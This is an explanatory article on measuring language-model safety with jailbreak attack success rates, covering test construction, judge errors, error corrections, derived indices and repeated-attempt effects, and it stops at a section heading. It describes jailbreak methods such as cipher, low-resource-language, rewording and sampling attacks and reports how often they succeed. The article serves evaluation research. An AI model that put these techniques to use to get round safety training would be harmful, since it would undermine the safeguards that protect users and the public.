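# Attack success rate and derived indices as measures of language model safety

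## Attack success rates, derived indices and the question between them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around that training. Researchers test models by attacking them, a practice called red teaming, and usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that an attack obtained a harmful answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found ASR in 66 of them. The next most common measure, a graded score for how harmful the responses are, appeared in 21.

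Many researchers are dissatisfied with a single percentage because it leaves out how much effort the attack took and how bad the resulting answer was, and because a model can get a perfect score by refusing every request. They have therefore proposed derived indices, which are safety measures that go beyond the plain rate (the attack success rate as the testers counted it). Proponents often defend these indices by showing that they correlate with attack success, but this does little to show that they improve on it.

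### How a jailbreak test produces a number

A test starts from a list of base prompts, which are harmful requests before any attack changes them. AdvBench, the most common list in the papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, has 520. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's test suite, uses 264 prompts, with 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy.

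The tester then applies an attack, a procedure that rewrites the base prompt or alters the model's settings to make compliance more likely. Published attacks range from role-play framings to strings of characters optimised by a computer search. The model responds, and a judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another model, labels the response a success or a failure. The judge should compare the response with the base prompt, not the rewritten version. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model agrees to a bomb-making request but then supplies a recipe for sauce. This response is labelled a failure because it does not carry out the request.

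After that the tester only has to count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the simplest version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

where *n* is the number of base prompts, *P<sub>i</sub>* is one of them, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the model's response, and *J* is the judge's label, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a tester runs one attack on 200 base prompts, takes one response to each, and the judge labels 30 of them successes. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. A real case looks the same. When Wan and colleagues ran one attack on two of Meta's older models, a human annotator counted 22 successes in 520 responses from Llama 2 and 26 in 520 from Llama 3, so the rates were 4.2% and 5.0%.

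The formula also covers the case in which the attack leaves the base prompt unchanged. Testers call the resulting rate a baseline, and it is often well above zero. In the MLCommons results, models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacked ones.

Studies of attack success rate use different denominators. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name suggests a fraction of attacks, but most published rates are fractions of attack *goals*, with one goal per base prompt. Maple and colleagues divide by the number of attacked responses, so they count the same request once for each attack they apply to it. If a tester allows many attempts per request and counts a success when any of them works, the rate rises even though the model has not changed.

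### Where the measure came from

The attack success rate predates chatbots. Maple and colleagues trace it to research on adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs that an adversary designs to make a machine learning system err. The textbook case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after changes too small to alter what it shows. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacking classifiers of radar images, early papers called the share of such errors the "error rate" or "fooling rate".

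By 2016, attack success rate was already used as it is now. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its three new attacks succeeded every time, on both defended and undefended networks. The 0.5% had depended on the attacks available at the time as much as on the defence, and the same caution applies to any low rate for a language model today.

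Successful attacks are easier to count for image classifiers than for language models. A photograph has a correct label, so no judge is needed to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, defined success as a predicted label that differs from the true one, and excluded images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. With language models, free text has no single correct label, and the usual formula counts requests that the model would have answered anyway as successful attacks.

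Zou and colleagues used a simple rule in place of the missing label in 2023, in one of the papers that set the pattern for jailbreak research. They counted an attack as failed if the response contained any phrase from a list of stock refusals, and as successful otherwise. The version of the list that Wan and colleagues reproduce has 37 phrases. Some are obvious, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but the list also includes "never" and "is not", which could easily appear in a fully compliant answer. The rule can also count a failed attack as successful. In one of their examples, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The rule records a successful attack because the response contains no refusal phrase.

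Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, describe how researchers then turned to language models as judges, partly to catch refusals that use none of the listed words. In *ACTR* (2026), which is typical of current practice, a GPT-4o judge determines whether the response meaningfully complies with the request. Phrase counting is still used. Wan and colleagues found it in 14 of their 76 papers, and *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) reports a refusal-keyword rate alongside the verdicts of two safety classifiers. The two methods can give very different rates. For attacks that use languages with little training data, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a mean rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a stricter model judge.

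### Derived indices

The most useful way to sort derived indices is by what an evaluator has to collect in order to compute them.

Some derived indices need little or no data beyond the existing labels. If, in the example of 200 requests, the model gave 150 refusals and 20 harmless or irrelevant replies besides the 30 harmful answers, the refusal rate is 75% and the harmful share of non-refused responses is 30/50, or 60%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports both measures alongside the attack success rate, and adds the difference between the attack success rate in each language and in English. The 60% and the 15% attack success rate count the same 30 harmful answers and differ only in the denominator, though the 60% sounds far more alarming. A model that refused 199 requests and gave one harmful answer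 would have a harmful share of 100%.

Other summaries of this type describe spread. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, proposes the standard deviation of an attack's success rate over repeated trials. It also proposes a concentration index, modelled on the one economists use for market share, to show whether an attack works on many models or only a few. The Resilience Gap of Maple and colleagues, another summary of this type, is the share of safe responses at baseline minus the share under attack. Some measures only restate others. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) notes that for image classifiers the attack success rate carries the same information as robust accuracy, the usual measure of how often a model withstands attack.

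That 2021 paper also includes an index that does more than restate the success rate. It multiplies the success rate by the share of attacks that a detector misses, which can't be calculated from success labels alone. Other indices of this sort also add new data, often about the resources an attack uses. In 2024, Dong and colleagues complained that there was no standard way to quantify an attack's efficiency. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) offers one, the average amount of computation an attack uses before it first reaches a 50% success rate. A higher figure means the model takes more computation to break.

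*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also accounts for severity, defining the risk of an attack as its probability of success, which the attack success rate can estimate, times the severity of the consequences. If every request gets the same severity, this product ranks models exactly as the rate does, so it adds information only through the severity ratings, which someone has to supply.

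Evaluators also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports the share of benign inputs wrongly rejected alongside two measures of attack success.

A proxy score can be computed without running attacks. *GradShield* (2026) studies models that lose their safety training when trained further on new data, and it computes such a score from logits, the raw numbers a language model assigns to every candidate for the next word. Refusals of harmful requests tend to open with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so the score is the logit for "I" minus the logit for "Sure". During further training, the score began to drop when the attack success rate (ASR) began to climb. The paper calls the score "well correlated with the ASR" and calls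 the ASR itself the primary measure of a model's harmfulness. The proxy is therefore judged by how well it matches the rate and is not meant to replace it as a standard.

### Is the rate the quantity of interest, or only an indicator of it?

Debates about attack success rates and derived indices tend to mix two questions that are better considered separately. One is whether the rate is what we want to know.

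Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new attack that scores 0.65 and an old one that scores 0.40. Calling the new attack better is a claim about more than the prompts in the experiment, just as survival rates of 65% and 40% in a drug trial matter for what they imply about future patients. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the true quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the estimand of a jailbreak test depends on a threat model with three parts: a criterion for what really counts as success, a population of harmful requests from which the test prompts come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Given all three, the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds on a request from that population, and the reported rate is an estimate of it.

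An estimate can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. For example, Wan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.66 for the difference between the 22 and 26 successes on the two Llama models, so a gap at least as large would appear about two times in three even if the models were equally vulnerable. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The count would be precise and repeatable, but it would have no bearing on safety. Using more test prompts improves reliability but would not make this count valid.

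Attack success rate directly estimates how often a given attack gets a given model to comply with requests of a given type, subject to the judge's errors. It does not by itself show whether the model is safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a jailbreak that yields unsafe text differs from an AI agent sending an unauthorised email, and that harmless-looking text can hide a database query the model has silently changed. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues from the same year in which rankings by attack success agreed only weakly with what was useful to a defender. It also cites an argument by Cai and colleagues that a yes-or-no label combines three separate questions: whether the model broke a safeguard, whether the response was substantial enough to use, and whether its content was accurate.

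These are good reasons to treat the rate as an indicator for broad claims, but weaker reasons to prefer a derived index, because many indices are calculated from the same labels. If the judge counts joke headlines as successes, that error carries over into the refusal-adjusted share, the gap from baseline and the product of rate and severity. Maple and colleagues list several faults of the attack success rate but still report it because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work.

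### Does an index add anything to the rate?

A derived index may add no information to the attack success rate, even if the rate is a poor indicator of safety. Whether a particular index adds any is a factual question about that index.

In the MLCommons results, the Resilience Gap shows a difference that attack success rates alone do not. Under attack, models gave unsafe responses to 16.67% of the violent-crime prompts and 16.05% of those on suicide and self-harm. At baseline the figures were 1.56% and 14.06%, so the Resilience Gap is about 15 points for violent crime and 2 for suicide and self-harm. It is less clear whether a defender should care about this difference, since an attacker gets an unsafe answer about one time in six in either category. The gap measures how much protection the attacks removed, which matters more to a developer deciding what to repair than to someone deciding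 whether the model is fit to release.

Most proponents support a derived index with its correlation with the attack success rate rather than with individual cases. This is often a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two measures place the same set of models. It is +1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A rank correlation of 0.95 across twenty models would be a good result for a proxy score, which is designed to reproduce the ordering without running the attacks. It would be a problem for an index meant to correct the rate, because the corrected ranking would be almost the same as the original. The share of requests on which the attack failed is just one minus the attack success rate, so it has a rank correlation of −1 with the rate and adds no information. A low correlation would not show that an index improves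 on the rate either, since random numbers would also correlate poorly with it.

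## How judges and test prompts shape the rate

Flawed test prompts or judge labels can shift an attack success rate by tens of percentage points and cause two models or two attacks to be ranked in the wrong order.

### When two rates can be compared

In an actual test, the tester uses available substitutes for each part of the threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. A finite list of prompts replaces the population of harmful requests, and a judge, *J*, replaces the true success criterion, *s*, which amounts to an expert's verdict on whether a response breaks the stated policy. The estimand, α, is the probability of success according to *s*, but the tester can only count successes according to *J*.

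They set two conditions for interpreting a difference between two rates as a difference in safety or attack strength. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two estimands to be worth comparing. A new drug isn't shown to be better than an old one if its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. Jailbreak papers make similar comparisons, for example when one attack gets 392 sampled responses per request and another gets one. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its own estimand accurately.

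Using the same procedure on both sides does not guarantee either condition. An intelligence test can't fairly compare children if some of them don't speak the language of the test. Identical procedures aren't always necessary, either. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but two ways of detecting it.

Comparisons between hazard categories are often incoherent. If the prompts about adult content are blunt and the prompts about hate speech are subtle, a gap between the two rates may only reflect how difficult the prompts are. Chouldechova and colleagues allow one clear exception, for tests whose prompts follow the distribution of real user requests. The gap then shows how much more often the system misbehaves in one category than in the other in practice.

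Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of attempts each attack gets can change which one has the higher success rate. They ran eight types of attack on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 requests from AdvBench. On Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in fiction got one response per request, while an attack that keeps rewording the request got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The rewording attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fiction attack. When they gave the fiction attack five responses per request and the rewording attack a single search of up to five rounds, the fiction attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%.

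The second set-up changed both the number of searches and the number of responses for the rewording attack, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each set-up only once. With 50 requests, chance can move a rate by about 14 points either way, but the difference between the two attacks changed by 82 points.

### Test prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreak attacks, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Models complied with many of these prompts without any attack, at rates from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the comparison, to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, this baseline rate reached 0.8 to 0.94. One adult content prompt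 asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy.

They went through one category, political activities, prompt by prompt. Under the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, complying with one of the ten prompts would clearly have been a violation, seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of them ask whether the model *can* do something, such as draft policy proposals for a candidate, without naming a candidate or a policy. Llama 3 sometimes replied by asking for details. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's explicit ban. Ten prompts are too few to establish how many of the 160 are harmless, but the high baselines suggest that other categories have the same problem.

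Harmless prompts in a test set can inflate the attack success rate and hide differences between models. Suppose that 50 of the 160 prompts are harmless, that every model answers them, and that the judge counts each answer as a success. A model that refuses every harmful request would still score 31%. Two models that comply with 10% and 30% of the remaining 110 prompts would score 38% and 52%, so a threefold difference in vulnerability would look modest. A developer could get below 31% only by training the model to refuse harmless questions.

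### How judge errors move the rate

A judge can err in two ways, and the effect on the rate depends on both. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that the judge wrongly labels as successes. A fraction α of the responses are harmful, and the judge catches TPR of them. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, are not harmful, and the judge flags FPR of those. The expected rate is the sum of the two contributions:

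$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, both systems have a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected attack success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second.

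If each system gives 1,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, the judge flags 450 harmful responses and 150 harmless ones from the first system, for a total of 600. From the second, it flags 380 harmful responses and 80 harmless ones, for a total of 460. It makes 200 mistakes on each system, but they are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. A paper that reports only the judge's overall accuracy, which is 80% on both systems, would therefore not show that the judge wrongly makes the first system look less safe.

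The formula also implies that the judged rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above that point. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, that point is 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for tests that measure how often a model answers correctly, and the same algebra applies if "correct" is replaced with "attack succeeded".

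Well-defended models have true success rates far below any likely crossover, so most of their recorded successes are false alarms. For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and a fairly good judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 others. The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false.

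In practice, a judge's errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both of their judges often mistook for compliance. In the same paper, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a ChatGPT judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

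### Changing the judge and nothing else

The clearest way to see a judge's influence is to change only the judge, keeping the attacks and responses fixed. Erez, Hofman and colleagues did this in *When Scanners Lie* (2026) with Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs batteries of attacks on a model and reports success rates. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 categories of attack. Most of Garak's own judges are simple rules, such as string searches. They compared these judges' labels with those of a language model, Grok-4.1, that applied a general rubric for attack success.

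The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Some disagreements can cancel when the tester adds up the successes, so if the labels differ on 30% of responses, the two success rates differ by at most 30 percentage points, and possibly by much less.

To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. Garak's judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some results worse. Erez and colleagues also estimated that a reported rate could be off by as much as 33 points in either direction. They based this on how often Grok-4.1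 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and it is a worst case because it assumes that every disagreement pushes the rate the same way.

All of these accuracy figures treat GPT-5.2's verdicts as the truth. To check those verdicts, the paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of the labels, with 10 false alarms and 4 misses. This check supports the finding that Garak's rules are often wrong, but it only weakly supports an exact accuracy figure for any one category.

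The study by Nguyen and colleagues helps explain why judges disagree. They scored responses with a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B, which applied a published rubric that checks for refusal and then grades how specific and convincing the answer is. They tested each attack on 150 combinations of request and model. The attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase list, 62.7% under the classifier, and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under Qwen3.

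Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection step had picked out. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase and repeats all the harmful content in the request, but it gives the attacker no useful information. This is a strong reason to believe the low figure over the high one for this attack.

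The strictest judge is not necessarily the most accurate. The classifier found no successes for the fiction attack, where Qwen3 found 56 out of 150. An attack based on persuasion techniques had the highest success rate of the eight under Qwen3, at 52.7%, but scored 6.7% under the classifier. Nobody has validated Qwen3 as a judge for these responses, and the researchers also used it to write or steer some of the attacks, which could favour those attacks. Vicuna had the highest average rate of the three models under all three judges, but the judges differed on which attack was strongest.

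False alarms also build up when the tester allows many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses, its errors are independent, and each request gets 50 attempts, the chance of at least one false success on a request is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39.5%. Such a judge could thus produce a success rate near 40% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. In their test, they asked Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times with no attack. The phrase list counted a success on every request, the classifier on 80% and Qwen3 on 50%. An informal reading by hand found successes on about 42%.

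*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on a larger scale. The researchers ran five types of attack, including plain requests, on four open models, using 100 prompts from a standard test set. One automatic judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful, on a scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. For plain requests, one judge classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses correctly and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

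A judge with near-chance accuracy on this sample could do better on a whole test, because the first judge had already removed most plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The sample also leaves out every harmful answer that the first judge missed. Its balance is unclear too. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, respectively. The counts fit better with its statement that responses became rarer as the harm score rose. If the counts are right, fewer than a quarter of the successes that the first judge recorded were real.

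The paper also tests the common remedy of taking a majority vote among several judges. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too. Erez and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote of three language models (88.1%) did no better than the best single model (89.3%). Combining judges, as the MLCommons benchmark does, averages out errors that differ from judge to judge but leaves the errors they share.

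### Correcting for known judge errors

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the expected rate can run backwards. Solving it for α gives

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for the failure rate of a language model, provided that TPR exceeds FPR. To get the two error rates, the tester has people label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, and compares their labels with the judge's.

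In the example of two equally vulnerable systems, the correction gives both the same rate. The first scored 0.60, which becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, and the second scored 0.46, which becomes (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the 0.60 comes from 1,000 judged responses, and the judge's error rates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses that people labelled. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60 around the corrected 0.50. The uncorrected rate would have a much narrower interval, 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the true value.

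In this example the tester would do better without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and the tester counted the harmful ones, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge beats direct human counting only if it is accurate enough. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, though one was on an easier benchmark. Calibration is also harder for models that rarely give harmful answers. To collect 100 harmful responses from a model that produces them 2% of the time, a tester has to look through about 5,000.

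The correction fails when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator, TPR − FPR, is then close to zero and small errors in the calibration figures become huge errors in the result. It can also fail, less severely, with a good judge and a safe model. If the judge flags 3% of responses and its estimated FPR is 5%, the corrected rate is negative, and the tester can conclude only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure.

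To reduce labelling, testers may also correct one model's score using the judge's error rates from another model. Applying the first system's error rates to the second system's 0.46 gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.27. The two systems then appear to differ by 23 points, although their raw scores differed by 14 and their true rates are equal.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data, using biology exam questions rather than jailbreaks. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing the stronger model's answers, for which TPR − FPR was only about 0.09. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but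 ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A different method that relies more on the human labels correctly estimated that the first model was more accurate, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler advises estimating TPR − FPR for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. For jailbreak tests, the findings on judge accuracy suggest doing this for each attack as well. Lee and colleagues' correction works even if the calibration and test sets have different shares of harmful answers, but it assumes that the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless responses are the same in both sets. An attack that makes models translate requests back into English can break this assumption, because it produces harmless translations that a calibration set of ordinary refusals would not contain.

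*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that the correction breaks down when the judge reports no failures. There may have been none, or the judge may be unable to detect the kind that occurred, and only independent human labels can distinguish the two cases. A reported rate of 0% is therefore weaker evidence of safety if no human has checked the responses.

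*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler adjustment, multiplying the rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. In its leading example, an attack that samples very large numbers of responses went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't correct for misses, since the product equals TPR × α, which is never more than the true rate α. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so precision measured on a model that often gives them will be too high for a model that rarely does.

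### What derived indices inherit

These faults affect every index computed from success labels, but the size of the error depends on how the index is calculated. False alarms raise the harmful share of non-refused responses by more percentage points than they raise the attack success rate. In the earlier example, the model refused 150 of 200 requests and the judge labelled 30 of its answers harmful. If 10 of those labels are false alarms, the attack success rate is 5 points too high (15% instead of 10%), and the harmful share is 20 points too high (60% instead of 40%).

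Gaps from baseline, such as the Resilience Gap in the MLCommons results, cancel some errors that affect the rates themselves. If a model answers a harmless prompt with or without an attack, the prompt adds equally to both rates and cancels in the difference, though it still dilutes the gap because it counts toward the total number of prompts. If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same with and without the attack, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, true rates of 10% and 30% are measured as 36% and 48%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

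That protection disappears if the attack changes how often the judge errs. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests both with and without the attack, and the judge's TPR is 0.90 throughout, but its FPR rises from 0.10 on plain requests to 0.30 on attacked ones. The measured rates are 18% and 36%, so the index shows an 18-point loss of protection even though the true rate did not change. The translated-back requests in the Nguyen study are false positives of this kind, since a model produces them only when given a translated request.

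Multiplying the attack success rate by a severity rating does not correct the judge's errors unless whoever assigns the severity reads each response and scores failed attacks as zero. Measures of how much effort an attack needs also depend on the judge to identify when the attack first succeeded. A false alarm ends the search early and makes the model look easier to break than it is, while a missed success makes it look harder.

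Computing a proxy score from a model's internals doesn't depend on a judge, but validating it against a judged attack success rate does. The *GradShield* score depends on the model's likely opening word, so it responds to much the same thing as a list of refusal phrases. The two could therefore correlate well even if many of the compliant-sounding answers contained nothing harmful.

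## How the rate changes with repeated attempts and attack variants

Even with sound test prompts and an accurate judge, the attack success rate depends on how many tries each request gets. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

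$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.05, this gives 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty.

Each request in a test set has its own success probability *p*. The one-shot rate, measured with one attempt per request, estimates the average of these probabilities. The success rate within *k* attempts also depends on how *p* varies across requests.

Two models can have the same attack success rate of 5% on a single attempt but different rates after repeated attempts. In Model A, each attempt at any request has a 5% chance of success. In Model B, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 50 independent attempts per request, the rate is about 92% for Model A and still 5% for Model B. Testing each request once cannot distinguish the two models, however many requests the test includes.

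These are the two extremes. If half the requests had *p* = 0.10 and the other half had *p* = 0, the one-shot rate would again be 5%, and the rate after 50 attempts would be about 50%. Uneven probabilities lower the rate after repeated attempts because more of the attempts go to requests that have already succeeded or never will. A one-shot rate of 5% alone is therefore compatible with any rate from 5% to 92% after 50 attempts.

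### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixes a best-of-many success rate with a single-attempt rate. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B and 0.31 for a rival attack. Their attack keeps the base prompt fixed and varies the model's sampling settings. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model then picked the response that seemed most harmful, and the judge assessed only that one. The rival attack, which optimises a string of characters over 500 steps, got one response per request.

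A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the rival attack as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings worked.

They also tested whether particular sampling settings make a model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. They used 100 prompts and two sizes of Llama 2, and took 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). However, the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

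The probabilities for individual prompts explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. The average barely changed, but the model became less like Model B and more like Model A.

Comparisons with a baseline are also skewed when attacks get more tries than the baseline does. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts, some of which ask for nothing harmful. They gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request but gave the plain prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B, they reported a success rate of 0.31 for the plain prompts, 0.88 for their best attack, and less than 0.6 for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries on the same model, at a very high temperature, the rate was 0.83.

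The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. The 0.83 also overstates the danger, because it includes the harmless prompts and any false positives that accumulated over 50 tries. The 17 attacks had the same prompts and about as many tries, so there is still good reason to doubt that most of them achieved more than repetition would have.

### Rates across an attack's variants

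An attacker can also try different versions of an attack. Many published attacks have settings to choose, such as a template or a number of rounds, and papers often report only the version that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additions. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) expresses how far the best version is from the average one:

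$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

It is 0 if all versions do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one tested version succeeds.

The tests of both measures used 100 prompts and two kinds of attack. In the first, which had nine versions, a second language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds. In the second, which had 36 versions, the attacker teaches the target model a cipher and sends the request in that cipher.

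| Attack and model | Best version | Mean of all versions | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Cipher, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Cipher, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Cipher, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Union Coverage exceeds the best version's rate by 18 to 33 points. It is the relevant number for a defender whose attacker can try every version on every request, whereas the best version's rate describes an attacker who must use one version for every request.

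Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's figures don't establish their explanation for the gap, which is that different versions succeed on different prompts. On Mistral, the three templates of the rewriting attack had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69% after three rounds. If each template's successes had fallen on prompts at random, at least one template would have succeeded on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 93%, of prompts. The actual figure was 88%. In all six comparisons (two models, each with one, two and three rounds), the combined rate was one to five points below the rate expected by chance. If the templates specialised in different prompts, the combined rate would tend to be above chance. Running one template three times might have produced almost as high a combined rate, but the study didn't test this.

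Both measures also depend on which versions the tester includes. Union Coverage can only rise as the list gets longer, so it can't fairly compare an attack with 36 versions to one with nine. VSM rises when the tester adds versions that don't work. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 cipher versions never succeeded, and leaving them out would cut VSM from 0.80 to 0.66. For the rewriting attack, the mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds. Counting only the three-round versions cuts VSM on Mistral from 0.425 to 0.14. A high VSM is a useful warning that the headline rate came from a favourable choice of settings, but its exact value depends on the tester's list as much as on the attack.

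### Requiring success every time

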